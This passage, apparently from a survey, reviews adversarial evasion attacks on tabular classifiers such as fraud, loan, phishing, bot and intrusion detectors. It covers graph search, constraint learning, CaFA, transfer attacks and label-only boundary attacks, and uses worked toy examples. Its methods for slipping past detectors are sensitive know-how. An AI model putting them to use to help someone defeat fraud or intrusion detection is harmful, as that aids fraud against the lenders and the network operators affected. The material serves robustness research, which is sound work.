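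FEAT's *regret*, the reward it loses by trying features other than the best of the L selected, is guaranteed to grow at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. The guarantee assumes that each feature's average reward stays the same, but each switch can change the effect of the next. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof for this case and rely on frequent restarts and on their measurements. Regret is also measured against the best single feature, so low regret does not mean that the attack has found the best combination.

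### Searching a graph of priced changes

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) treats the attack as a search for a path through a graph. Each point is a possible row, and each connection is a change the attacker can make, weighted by the resources it requires. The attacker wants the path with the lowest total weight from the original row to one that the model misclassifies.

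They use A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that always continues from the row with the lowest sum of the cost so far and a lower bound on the remaining cost. For a linear model, the lower bound is the cost of an attack that may use fractional values. In the toy fraud detector, suppose the cost is the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes in all columns. Adding or removing one payment then costs 1, and changing the device costs 2. The model's largest weight is 2, so the lower bound is z/2.

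1. The original row has cost nothing so far and needs at least 0.9 / 2 = 0.45 more.
2. The search adds its neighbours. The row with 4 payments has cost 1 and needs at least 0.95 more. The row with 2 payments has cost 1 and already evades the model. The phone and tablet rows have cost 2 and evade it too.
3. The row with 2 payments has the lowest total, so the search stops there.

A guarantee that no lower-cost evasion exists in the graph is much stronger than what the other attacks can give, because it limits what every attacker with the same options and costs could achieve. It holds only if the estimate of the remaining cost never exceeds the true cost, and for nonlinear models such an estimate takes a lot of computation or is unavailable. The guarantee also does not cover changes that the graph leaves out.

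Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on a logistic regression that detects Twitter bots. They divided numerical features into 20 ranges, and each change either moved a feature to the next range or changed whether the account used a particular app. On average, 2.2 changes were enough to make a bot look human. The fractional attack understated the true minimum cost by a factor of up to 26, compared with about 2.2 (1 / 0.45) in the toy example.

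The drawback is that the graph can have dⁿ rows when each of n features has d categories, and A* may have to visit a large share of them. Multiplying the lower limit by 5 reduced the running time a thousandfold on the bot data. The result is then only guaranteed to cost at most five times the minimum, although every row the basic attack found this way still had the minimum cost.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give up the guarantee for speed. Their best-first search keeps only one candidate and chooses the change with the largest gain in score per unit of cost. In the toy example, buying the phone lowers the probability of fraud by 0.64 at a cost of 2, or 0.32 per unit. Dropping a payment lowers it by 0.24 at a cost of 1. The search therefore chooses the phone, which costs twice the minimum, because dropping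 the payment would also have succeeded. With a budget of 1, the search would have to drop the payment.

This search needs only the model's scores, so it works on tree models. The work at each step grows in proportion to the number of alternatives, and one row takes thousands of evaluations. Across three kinds of model, the median attack cost no more than the optimum, the average was 1.8 times the optimum, and a few cost over 100 times as much. Keeping 10 or 100 candidates instead of one didn't raise the success rate. Against TabNet, the search succeeded more often and at lower cost than a version of PGD that converted its results to valid categories, even when PGD ran for 1,000 steps. (BF*, the slow attack in the 2024 comparison with CAA, belongs to the same family.)

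Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on one another, and their graph connects rows that differ in exactly one feature. That design would fail on the instalment formula, because no two feasible rows differ only in the loan amount or only in the instalment. The earlier framework allows a single connection to change several features, but someone has to define those changes.

### How far apart are two categories?

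Changing a desktop to a phone is one change of device, but it alters two columns, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. Its size depends on how one counts:

| Measure | Size of one category switch |
|---|---|
| Number of original features changed | 1 |
| L0 (encoded columns changed) | 2 |
| L1 | 2 |
| L2 | 1.41 |
| L∞ | 1 |

A budget can therefore unintentionally rule out categorical attacks. If the distance includes one-hot columns with values of 0 and 1, an L2 budget of 0.5, as in the 2024 experiments, is too small for even one switch. The attack can then change only numerical features, even if the researchers listed the categories as mutable. The 2021 botnet budget of 4 would allow eight switches. An L∞ budget below 1 allows none, while a budget of exactly 1 allows every category to change at once.

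Counts have a milder version of this problem. A count from 0 to 4, scaled to run from 0 to 1, moves in steps of 0.25, so the 2021 loan budget of 0.2 is too small to change it.

Other encodings have different problems. Dividing each one-hot column by its standard deviation makes rare categories look distant. The column for a category in half the rows moves by 2, while the column for a category in 1% of rows moves by about 10. Numbering the categories 1, 2, 3 makes the distance depend on an arbitrary order. If one-hot columns represent ranges of a number, such as account age, jumping from the first range to the last has the same L1 distance as moving to the next one. Kulynych and colleagues avoid this by adding up the steps from one range to the next.

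AURORA adds 2 to a row's distance for each category switched, and treats the row as plausible up to a threshold of 2 per categorical feature plus a small allowance for the numerical ones. The intrusion detector has two categorical features, so the threshold is just over 4, and an attack can switch both without reducing the row's weight. The median distance for constrained HopSkipJump was 4.0, which suggests that a typical successful row had both features switched.

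Kireev and colleagues measure a change by what it costs the attacker, since nobody can say whether replacing an Android phone with an iPhone is "imperceptible". When they need a smooth measure for training more robust models, they multiply half the L1 distance by the price of the cheapest alternative category. Half the L1 distance is 1 for a complete switch and 0.4 for a change from (1, 0, 0) to the fractional device (0.7, 0.4, 0.1). If a phone costs the fraudster $50 and a tablet $300, the measure prices the fractional change at $20 and a complete switch to either device at $50. This understates the price of the tablet, so the model trains against an attacker who is somewhat stronger than the real one.

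## Can the constraints be learned from the data?

Few datasets come with a list of constraints, and writing one requires someone who knows how the values in every column are produced. Several research teams have therefore tried to learn the constraints from the data. An algorithm looks for combinations of values that never, or almost never, occur in genuine data and treats them as forbidden. But a combination can be possible and still be absent because nobody has recorded it yet.

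### How good is a learned set of constraints?

*CaFA*, which presents an attack of the same name (Cost-aware Feasible Attacks), uses two measures:

- *Completeness* is the share of genuine test rows that satisfy every learned constraint.
- *Soundness* is the share of deliberately corrupted rows that break at least one learned constraint. The researchers take test rows that satisfy the learned set and change each one so that it breaks a rule they already know to be true.

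As with a faulty hand-written list, low soundness makes attacks look stronger than they are, and low completeness can make them look weaker.

Suppose a lender's real rule is that a 60-month loan must be at least $5,000. The test rows are 36-month loans of $3,000 and $12,000, and 60-month loans of $6,000 and $20,000. To break the rule in every row, a tester extends the $3,000 loan to 60 months, extends the $12,000 loan to 60 months and cuts it to $2,000, and cuts the $6,000 and $20,000 loans to $4,500 and $1,000.

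| Learned constraint | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 4 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0% |
| 60-month loans are at least $2,500 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 67% |
| 60-month loans are at least $10,000 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 86% |

The $10,000 rule wrongly rejects the genuine $6,000 loan, so the soundness test leaves that loan out. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two measures, 2cs/(c + s). It is low for a set that accepts everything and for one that rejects nearly everything.

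The same trade-off appears in the results for a bank's marketing data, where the model predicts whether a client will buy a service. Denial constraints and Valiant's algorithm, which the table compares, are two ways of learning rules:

| Learned set | Number of constraints | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
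| Denial constraints, best F1 | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% | 25.2% |

The soundness figures rest on only four known rules. One requires students to be single and no older than 35, so a married student counts as an impossible client, even though 0.2% of the genuine rows break this rule. The corrupted values are also random, whereas an attack makes small, deliberate changes that a loose rule is more likely to miss. Soundness of 75% therefore probably overstates the share of impossible rows that the constraints would catch in an actual attack.

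### Valiant's algorithm

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned constraints with a method that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. It starts with every possible constraint and deletes each one that a genuine row breaks.

For example, a dataset might have two yes-or-no features, x₁ for whether a customer paid by card and x₂ for whether the record includes a card number. There are four possible clauses. The data contain two kinds of row, (no, no) and (yes, yes).

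| Clause | Row (no, no) | Row (yes, yes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ | Breaks it | Satisfies it | Deleted |
| x₁ or not x₂ | Satisfies it | Satisfies it | Kept |
| not x₁ or x₂ | Satisfies it | Satisfies it | Kept |
| not x₁ or not x₂ | Satisfies it | Breaks it | Deleted |

The two surviving clauses together require x₁ and x₂ to be equal, so a payment has a card number exactly when the customer paid by card. The method needs no examples of impossible rows. But a single faulty record of a card payment without a number would cause it to permanently delete the clause "not x₁ or x₂".

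When features have more than two values, each clause lists some values of every feature, and a row satisfies the clause if it has any of them. Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate this with one feature that can be A, B, C or D and another that can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The genuine rows are A4, B4, C4 and D1. What the algorithm learns depends on k, the number of values that a clause lists for each feature:

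| k | Clauses kept | Rows accepted, out of 16 | Accepted rows that are not in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ("D or 4") | 7 | D2, D3, D4 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | D4 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | None |

With k = 3, the algorithm has memorised the data, and an attacker could only succeed by turning a row into an exact copy of a training row.

Sheatsley and colleagues use "sound" in a stricter, formal sense, in which a set of constraints is sound if every row it accepts obeys the true rules of the domain. They prove that the learned set is sound at the largest k, which follows easily because it then accepts only rows already in the data. Their experiments use k = 1, the most permissive setting, to give the attacker the most freedom. The proof does not cover this setting, so the 7.9% in the bank table, which is also for k = 1, does not contradict it.

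Numerical features reduce precision further, because the algorithm needs a short list of values and must group numbers into bins. If one bin holds all instalments from $300 to $400, no learned rule can tell a correct instalment of $352 from an incorrect one of $332, so this method cannot learn the instalment formula.

Wide tables are also a problem. Even with k = 1, the initial number of clauses is the product of the number of values each feature can take. A dataset with 28 features, as many as LCLD has, and only four values per feature would start with 4²⁸, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, clauses. Sheatsley and colleagues cut NSL-KDD, an old dataset of network intrusions, from 41 features to 11, and their model's accuracy fell from 77% to 70%. They learned 5,330 clauses from it and another 1,995 from a phishing dataset with 10 features.

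Some of the learned rules match what network engineers know, such as that a connection rejected during the handshake carries zero bytes of data. Other rules only describe how past attackers behaved. For example, the algorithm learned that connections with certain handshake errors towards one service go to many different destinations, which is typical of attackers probing a network. No protocol requires future attackers to follow that pattern. Still, rules learned from the training rows alone carried over well to new data, rejecting 1.7% of the test rows for network traffic and 0.45% for phishing.

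### Projecting a row with a logic solver

An ordinary attack knows nothing of these clauses. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore let the attack finish and then repair its output with DPLL (Davis-Putnam-Logemann-Loveland), a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of logical clauses:

1. If the altered row breaks a clause, the method counts how many clauses each feature's current value satisfies.
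2. It frees the 20% of features with the lowest counts and fixes all the others. With ten features, this frees two.
3. DPLL gives one free feature a value and works out which values this forces on the other free features. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries another value.

For example, an attack might produce a flow that combines the SSH service with UDP, although SSH runs only over TCP. If the service is free to change, DPLL can replace it with DNS, which can run over UDP. This makes the row consistent, but DPLL doesn't take the model into account, so the repair may also restore the correct prediction.

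PGD changes almost every feature, so its rows tend to break many clauses. Sheatsley and colleagues designed an alternative, the *Constrained Saliency Projection* (CSP), that changes one feature at each step. For every feature, CSP calculates how an increase would affect the score of the attacker's target class and the combined score of the other classes. If the two effects have the same sign, the feature's saliency is zero. Otherwise, its saliency is the product of the two effects, so effects of +0.6 and −0.4 give a saliency of size 0.24. CSP moves the feature with the largest saliency by a small amount, then recalculates the saliencies for the next step. After the last step, it passes the row to DPLL.

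Up to 82% of the rows from ordinary PGD broke the learned constraints. After 10 iterations, close to 60% already did, compared with at most 10% for CSP. Enforcing the constraints restored up to 34% of the phishing model's accuracy under PGD. As with robust accuracy, a row that DPLL could not repair counted as correctly classified. DPLL could not repair about 40% of the PGD rows for phishing, but it repaired nearly all of the CSP rows.

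Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that domains with constraints are inherently more robust than domains without them, such as images.

### Denial constraints

*CaFA* uses a kind of rule from database research. A *denial constraint* is a list of comparisons between two rows that cannot all be true at once. For two loans x and x′, an example is:

not (x.amount > x′.amount and x.rate ≥ x′.rate and x.term ≤ x′.term and x.instalment < x′.instalment)

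Under this constraint, a loan cannot have a smaller instalment than another loan if it is larger, its rate is at least as high and its term is no longer. In the toy example of PGD, the attack produced a loan of $10,600 at 1% over 36 months with an instalment of $302. The constraint rejects this altered row because all four comparisons are true against the genuine $10,000 loan, which has an instalment of $332.14.

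The precision of such a constraint depends on the rows available for comparison. A $10,600 loan should have an instalment of $352.07. An incorrect instalment of $340 would pass the comparison with the $10,000 loan but fail one with a genuine loan of $10,300, which has an instalment of $342.11. Using more genuine rows brings the check closer to the formula, but each pairing of a constraint with a comparison row adds another condition for the attack to satisfy.

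The FastADC algorithm mines constraints from the training data. Unlike Valiant's algorithm, it can keep a constraint that up to 1% of the data violates, so one mistyped record no longer eliminates a useful constraint. It also works on raw numbers without binning them. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers let it compare a feature only with the same feature in the other row. They then ranked the constraints, favouring short ones with few violations and strong support in the data, and kept the best 5,000, each with a single comparison row. Using so few comparison rows makes the constraints coarse, which may explain some of the impossible rows they miss.

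### From mined constraints to an attack

CaFA mines its constraints once, in advance. For each row, it then runs TabPGD, a version of PGD, and repairs the result with a solver.

TabPGD scales its steps to each feature's range. In the experiments, a numerical feature may move by at most a thirtieth of its range, in steps a hundredth of that size. At every iteration, the attack treats the three types of feature differently:

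- Continuous features take the step as it is.
- Whole-number features take the step and the attack rounds the result.
- For a categorical feature, the attack keeps a running total of the gradient for each category and selects the category with the highest total.

The running total avoids the problem in the toy fraud detector, where a step was too short to turn a desktop into a phone and rounding restored the desktop. TabPGD would choose the phone at once, because it has the highest gradient of the loss. Counts are harder to change. If the length of a web address ranges over 300 characters, one step changes it by only 0.1 characters, which rounding to the nearest whole number would cancel. Changes to such counts must come from the attack's random starting point or from a different rounding rule in the code. A count with a range below 30 cannot change by even one unit within the budget.

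An optional extension, CWL0, reduces the number of changed features. It runs TabPGD repeatedly and, after each run, freezes the feature that contributed least to the attack, until the attack fails. The contribution of feature i is gᵢδᵢ/Rᵢ, where g is the gradient, δ the change and R the feature's range.

For the repair, CaFA uses Z3, a solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic. CaFA frees features in the same order as Sheatsley and colleagues, but allows up to half of them to change and searches for the smallest number that makes the repair possible.

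### What CaFA achieved

The researchers attacked two kinds of neural network on three datasets: phishing (10 features), bank marketing (11 features) and Adult (13 features, predicting whether a person has a high income). The table gives the share of rows that fooled a standard network and also satisfied the 5,000 denial constraints:

| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, then solver | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
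| C-PGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| TabPGD, then solver | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| TabPGD with CWL0, then solver | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |

CWL0 hardly affects success on two of the datasets. It cuts the average number of changed features from 5.5 to 3.1 on phishing, from 6.7 to 4.1 on the bank data and from 5.1 to 3.2 on Adult. The lower averages amount to 25% to 37% of the features, slightly more than the 15% to 30% stated in the paper's text. MoEvA2 changed fewer features than CaFA on phishing and the bank data, but moved them much further. On phishing, its largest change averaged 20% of a feature's range, compared with 2% for CaFA.

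The attacks did not have a common budget, so these are not feasible success rates in the strict sense. PGD and C-PGD had a step size of 1 and a distance limit of 100, which is practically no limit on normalised data. Such large steps probably contribute to their poor results, although the researchers say they chose each attack's settings to maximise its feasible success.

On phishing, TabPGD without the solver fooled the network on 99.8% of rows, but only 19.3% of rows both fooled it and were feasible. The solver raised that share to 67.0% but lowered the raw success rate to 78.5%. Using CWL0 instead of the solver gave 47.4%, even though CWL0 doesn't use the mined constraints. A row with only two changed features has fewer opportunities to break a relation than one with five or six.

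The solver often fails. On the bank data, a third of the rows still broke a denial constraint after CaFA's repair. Some of these rows may have broken the constraints before the attack, since 11.7% of the genuine bank rows do.

### Do constraints make a model robust?

CaFA can also use the clauses from Valiant's algorithm, which allows a direct test of the 2021 conclusion. On phishing data, with those clauses as the constraints, the results were:

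| Attack | Feasible success |
|---|---|
| PGD, as reported in 2021 | 60.0% |
| CSP, as reported in 2021 | 60.0% |
| The 2021 PGD, as the CaFA researchers reconstructed it | 32.4% |
| PGD with better settings | 67.1% |
| TabPGD, then solver | 82.5% |
| TabPGD with CWL0, then solver | 87.6% |

On the bank data, ordinary PGD had a success rate of 26.9%, compared with 87.8% for the full CaFA attack. On Adult, the rates were 51.2% and 83.2%. *CaFA* presents these results as evidence against the claim that constraints greatly reduce an attacker's success.

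The two teams' attacks differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Sheatsley and colleagues | CaFA |
|---|---|---|
| Features the solver may change | At most 20% (2 of 10) | Up to 50% (5 of 10) |
| Steps | 0.01 for every continuous feature | Scaled to each feature's range |
| Extra limits | Values must stay within those seen for the row's original class | None by class |
| Bins for numbers | Found by a clustering method, OPTICS | Six per feature, found by k-means |
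| Phishing network | One hidden layer of 20 units | Five hidden layers of 128 units |

The number of features the solver may change seems especially important. In the 2021 PGD result, as CaFA lists it, 60.0% of the rows satisfied the constraints after projection and the same 60.0% fooled the model, so every row that DPLL repaired was a successful attack. The remaining 40% counted as failed attacks because DPLL found no solution by changing two features, which doesn't show that none existed.

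The limits by class have a similar effect. Sheatsley and colleagues wanted an altered attack to remain a plausible attack, so a flood of traffic had to keep a packet rate already seen in such floods. That requirement is sensible, and CaFA's higher success may be partly due to omitting it. The reconstruction of the 2021 attack doesn't show how much each difference matters, because there was no public code to copy and its results look quite unlike the original ones. In the reconstruction, 89.4% of rows satisfied the constraints, but only 32.4% both satisfied them and fooled the model.

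The 87.6% success rate shows that these clauses give the phishing model little protection. But the clauses are very permissive. On phishing, 77.7% of CaFA's rows satisfied them before the solver made any change, and on the bank data they failed to catch 92% of the corrupted rows. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a full set of true rules would protect a model.

The denial constraints provide better evidence on that question. As the researchers enlarged the set for the bank data, its F1 rose from 13% to 80% and CaFA's success rate fell from about 78% to about 30%. Adding a constraint can only reduce the rows available to the attacker, so some loss is unavoidable even for the best possible attack. But a larger set also makes the solver's task harder and rejects more genuine rows, and the experiment does not separate these effects. The 2021 paper was therefore right that constraints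 hinder attackers, but its phishing result exaggerated how much, because much of the apparent robustness came from a weak repair step.

The quality of the mined rules limits what we can learn about real attackers from any of these figures. When CaFA rebuilt altered rows as actual phishing pages, using the denial constraints brought no improvement.

### CaFA against kernel machines

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* applies CaFA to models that predict by comparing a new row with the training rows. A kernel machine calculates f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), where K measures the similarity between x and the training row xᵢ, and αᵢ is a learned weight. The researchers tested kernel ridge regression (KRR), which uses a fixed measure of similarity, and a recursive feature machine (RFM), which learns how much weight each feature should have in the comparison. With a budget of 0.03, close to the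 original CaFA setting, accuracy changed as follows from before the attack to after the repair:

| Dataset | Neural network | KRR | RFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.8% → 38.1% | 92.6% → 36.8% | 95.2% → 56.4% |
| Bank | 87.8% → 80.8% | 89.7% → 85.6% | 89.7% → 66.2% |
| Adult | 84.3% → 61.3% | 72.4% → 45.4% | 80.8% → 33.7% |

The paper concludes that kernel machines are more robust on phishing and the bank data, and less robust on Adult. The table supports a narrower claim, since RFM does better than the neural network on phishing but worse on the bank data, while KRR does better on the bank data but worse on phishing.

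These numbers are not robust accuracies as usually defined, because the researchers calculated accuracy under attack only on rows that satisfied the mined constraints. Each model is therefore judged on a different selection of rows, which can produce odd results. Before the repair, KRR's accuracy on the bank data rose from 89.5% to 91.9% as the budget grew from 0.01 to 0.075, although a larger budget cannot make a model harder to fool.

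About 88% of the bank's clients did not buy the service and about 75% of the people in Adult do not have a high income, so a model that always predicted the more common outcome would match the neural network's pre-attack accuracy on the bank data and beat KRR's on Adult.

### Letting a model of the data replace the rules

Some attacks train a second model on genuine rows and use it, instead of explicit constraints, to keep altered rows close to the *manifold*, the region where genuine data lie. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, by Mathov and colleagues (2022). A neural network converts each row into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the features vary together. The attack then adjusts correlated features along with the ones it changes on purpose.

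A variational autoencoder can serve the same purpose. Its encoder compresses a row into a few numbers, and its decoder turns such numbers back into a full row. The attack changes the compressed numbers and decodes the result. Because the decoder was trained on genuine loans, it will usually pair a larger amount with a larger instalment, even if nobody has written that rule down.

Itzhakev and colleagues use a more direct method for features that depend on others, such as body mass index, which depends on height and weight. They train a regression model to predict the dependent feature, and after each change they replace its value with the prediction. This resembles CAPGD's repair operator, but uses a learned approximation instead of the formula. The method works only if the dependencies are not circular.

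The approximation is the weak point of all these methods. Suppose a linear regression model predicts the instalment on a $10,000 loan over 36 months from the interest rate. It fits the correct instalments at 0.5% a month ($304.22) and 1.5% ($361.52) exactly, but at 1% it predicts $332.87, where the formula gives $332.14. A loan with that predicted instalment looks typical, so no measure of likelihood would single it out, but a lender's system that recalculates instalments to the cent would reject it because it is 73 cents off.

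A more flexible model would make a smaller error, but a decoder that outputs continuous numbers will almost never satisfy an equation exactly. This fits the poor results of generative models in the test that Dyrmishi and colleagues cite. A model can also make the opposite mistake. A very small loan over 60 months may be rare enough to look implausible even though the lender offers it.

Likelihood is more useful for judging whether a defender would notice an altered row. Itzhakev and colleagues propose comparing each altered row only with genuine rows of the class that the model now predicts for it. For example, an interest rate of 2% a month may be common among all loans but rare among those that borrowers repay. If an attack makes the model predict that such a loan will be repaid, the rate stands out only when the loan is compared with repaid loans. Itzhakev and colleagues also point out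 that Mathov and colleagues reported success rates and the number of changed features but did not evaluate whether the altered rows were coherent.

A generative model can include a final step that corrects each generated row until it satisfies a written list of constraints. The row is then typical of the data and exactly consistent with the list, but somebody has to supply constraints such as the instalment formula.

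## What can an attacker do when the model is hidden or gives no gradients?

CaFA, C-PGD and CAPGD all compute gradients from the model's parameters. A loan applicant never sees those parameters, only a form and a decision. Some models, such as random forests, have no usable gradient even with full access to the model. In either case, an attacker can still search for an adversarial input by querying the model, or craft one against a different model and submit it to the target.

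### What the attacker may lack

| Missing | Attacks this rules out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | PGD, C-PGD, CAPGD and PCAA on the target itself | Searches that use scores or labels; attacks on a substitute model |
| Scores | MoEvA2, greedy search and best-first search as well | Attacks that need only the predicted label; a substitute |
| Repeated queries | Every attack that learns from the target's answers | A substitute |
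| Training data | A substitute trained on the same rows | A substitute trained on similar data, or on the target's answers to queries |
| Feature engineering | Direct changes to the columns that the model receives | Changes to the original form, payment or web page |
| Constraint list | Penalties and repair based on that list | Constraints learned from data; attacks that change few features |

Hidden feature engineering both helps and hinders an attacker. If a lender calculates the ratio of instalment to income internally, the ratio always matches the rest of the row, as the XOR columns would in a deployed system. But the applicant can no longer calculate which change to the form would help.

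### Attacking a substitute model

A *transfer attack* has three steps:

1. The attacker trains a substitute on whatever labelled rows are available.
2. The attacker runs an ordinary attack, such as CAA, on the substitute.
3. The attacker submits the altered row to the real target.

This works when the two models have learned similar patterns. It needs only one query, which is also the real attempt.

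In the 2023 version of their attack paper, Simonetto and colleagues tested ten kinds of attacker. They combined five levels of access with two levels of knowledge, in which the attacker either knows the relations between columns or ignores them. (CAA in this version runs C-PGD before CAPGD and MoEvA2.) Each cell of the table gives robust accuracy first with the constraints known and then with them unknown:

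| Attacker's access | LCLD, RLN | URL, RLN | CTU-13, VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.1% | 94.4% | 95.1% |
| The model itself | 0.1% / 54.2% | 12.3% / 22.4% | 40.8% / 95.0% |
| Scores from 10,000 queries per row | 0.6% / 54.2% | 23.6% / 24.3% | 40.8% / 95.0% |
| Substitute, full training set | 18.5% / 67.3% | 39.7% / 43.1% | 95.1% / 95.1% |
| Substitute, 10% of the training set | 30.9% / 67.9% | 53.3% / 58.9% | 95.1% / 95.1% |
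| Substitute, other data from the same distribution | 23.1% / 68.0% | 51.8% / 53.0% | 95.1% / 95.1% |

On LCLD, an attacker with no access to the model or its training rows can fool it on about 66% of the loans it classified correctly before the attack. But this attacker knows the columns and the constraints, and has labelled loans from the same lender. Simonetto and colleagues suggest that this scenario can represent an attack on one bank using another bank's public data. Two banks have different customers and lending rules, so a real attack of that kind would probably succeed less often.

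Training the substitute model on other data from the same distribution worked better than training it on a tenth of the target's actual training set, probably because the smaller set gave it too little to learn from.

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that, on all three datasets, an attacker "absolutely needs" to know the constraints. The results support this for LCLD and CTU-13 but not for URL, where ignoring the constraints makes a transfer attack against RLN only 1 to 6 percentage points less effective. A genuine address with a modest change often still satisfies URL's inequalities and if-then rules.

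The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of substitute. Against RLN on URL, with the full training set and known constraints, robust accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 63.0% depending on the substitute and the random seed. A lucky attacker could therefore do better than the averages in the table, but an attacker who cannot test the target doesn't know which substitute is best.

No transfer attack worked on CTU-13, but this is limited evidence of safety. The attack found few or no adversarial rows for two of the three substitutes, RLN and TabTransformer, so it had almost nothing to transfer from them. Longer genetic searches showed that RLN does have such rows. The third substitute, VIME, provides better evidence, because many rows fooled it and those rows failed against both other models.

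Adversarial training stopped most transfer attacks. On LCLD, it raised RLN's robust accuracy from 18.5% to 70.1% against attacks transferred from a substitute trained on the full training set, although VIME's reached only 38.1%. The substitutes in these tests were not adversarially trained, so the figures do not cover an attacker who guesses the defence and trains the substitute the same way.

### Finding the boundary from labels alone

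*Decision-based* attacks use only predicted labels to search for the *decision boundary*, which separates rows that the model places in different classes. They usually start from a row that already has the label the attacker wants, such as a loan that the model predicts the borrower will repay. They then move it towards the attacker's own row while keeping that label.

Boundary Attack changes a row in random steps. Each step moves the row while keeping it about the same distance from the original, then moves it slightly closer. If the model still gives the desired label, the attack keeps the new row.

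HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019, uses its queries more efficiently:

1. It tests the point halfway between the original row and the current one, and keeps the half that contains the boundary. Ten such queries narrow the gap about a thousandfold.
2. At the boundary, it submits many slightly altered copies. It averages the alterations, with a plus sign for those that get the desired label and a minus sign for the rest. The result approximates the gradient's direction.
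3. It moves in that direction and returns to the first step.

These steps can produce invalid rows in tabular data. A $10,000 loan at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14 over 36 months or $222.44 over 60 months. The point halfway between these two versions is a 48-month loan with an instalment of $277.29. The lender doesn't offer that term, and if it did, the instalment would be $263.34. With one-hot encoding, the point halfway between a desktop and a phone is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which doesn't represent any device. Only linear relations are guaranteed to hold, because any point between two rows that satisfy them also satisfies them.

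The starting row is also a problem, because another borrower's loan may have the right label due to a clean credit history, which the attacker cannot copy. When the attack restores the applicant's immutable features, the label may change. In the second step, rounding erases small changes to a count, so the attacker learns nothing from those queries.

Itzhakev and colleagues adapted both attacks for tables. They limit numerical features to ranges based on the data, keep binary features at 0 or 1, restrict categories to valid codes and change only mutable features. They also adjust dependent features with the regression models described earlier. This helps with their intensive-care dataset, where 5 of the 74 features depend on others. Some of these come from clinical scoring systems that use measurements missing from the table, so an attacker couldn't recalculate them exactly from the table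 alone.

Category codes can mislead this kind of search because their order is arbitrary. If desktop is coded as 1, phone as 2 and tablet as 3, the midpoint between desktop and tablet is phone.

### A boundary attack designed for tables

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, propose a label-only attack that handles numbers and categories together:

1. It ranks the features by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each one contributes to a prediction.
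2. It makes random changes, mostly to influential features, and enlarges them until the label changes.
3. It searches between the last row that failed and the first that succeeded, halving the gap each time.
4. It moves features back towards their original values one at a time, and keeps each move only if the row still fools the model.

The attack also projects every change onto the valid ranges, types and domain rules that the user supplies. Kazoom and colleagues tested it on five datasets and eight models, including XGBoost, random forests and TabPFN. It succeeded 95.4% to 100% of the time and took an average of 3.3 to 10 iterations, where 10 was the limit. On credit-card approvals, it needed all 10 iterations against seven of the eight models.

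These figures count iterations, not queries, so they don't show how many submissions the attack needs. The paper's formula allows up to K·d queries for the last step, where d is the number of features and K is the number of moves tried for each. With 15 features and 10 moves each, the last step alone could take 150 queries. Calculating SHAP values also requires a model's outputs on many inputs, so an attacker who sees only labels would have to make extra queries or use a substitute model.

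The main results omit how far the rows moved. A search that can keep enlarging its changes until the label flips will nearly always succeed, so a success rate near 100% is weak evidence that the attack works when the size of the changes is limited.

In two of the datasets, changing a row may also change its correct answer. In TicTacToe, the board determines whether a player has won, and in Balance-Scale, the weights and distances determine which way the scale tips.

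### Why tree ensembles have no useful gradient

Each tree in a random forest or boosted-tree model sorts a row into a leaf, which holds the number that the tree contributes to the score. The score changes only when a feature crosses a cut-off, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Suppose a toy model adds the outputs of two trees and predicts default if the total is above zero:

- The first tree gives −0.4 if the instalment is below $320, and +0.5 otherwise.
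- The second gives −0.3 if the loan amount is below $9,800, and +0.2 otherwise.

The $10,000 loan with a $332.14 instalment scores 0.7. Lowering the instalment by a dollar doesn't change the score, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Lowering it to $319.99 reduces the score to −0.2, and the model then predicts repayment.

An attacker who has the trees can find the best attack exactly. In 2016, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph wrote this search as a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each cut-off gets a variable that is 1 if the row is below it and 0 if not. The program then requires that:

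- The answers for each feature agree. An instalment below $320, for example, is also below $400.
- Each tree ends at exactly one leaf, the one that fits those answers.
- The leaves add up to a score on the attacker's side of the threshold.

Among the rows that meet these conditions, the solver looks for the one closest to the original. If it finishes, it has proved that no closer row fools the model, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble. Successful changes to different rows tend to involve the same small set of features, and Cascioli and colleagues used this in 2024 to speed up repeated attacks.

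Such a program can also include linear constraints. In the toy example, if the rate and term are fixed, the instalment is always 0.0332143 times the amount. With that constraint added, the attack can no longer lower the instalment alone and has to cut the loan to about $9,634, which takes it below both cut-offs. If the attacker can change the interest rate too, the formula becomes nonlinear and no longer fits a linear program.

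### Attacking trees without seeing them

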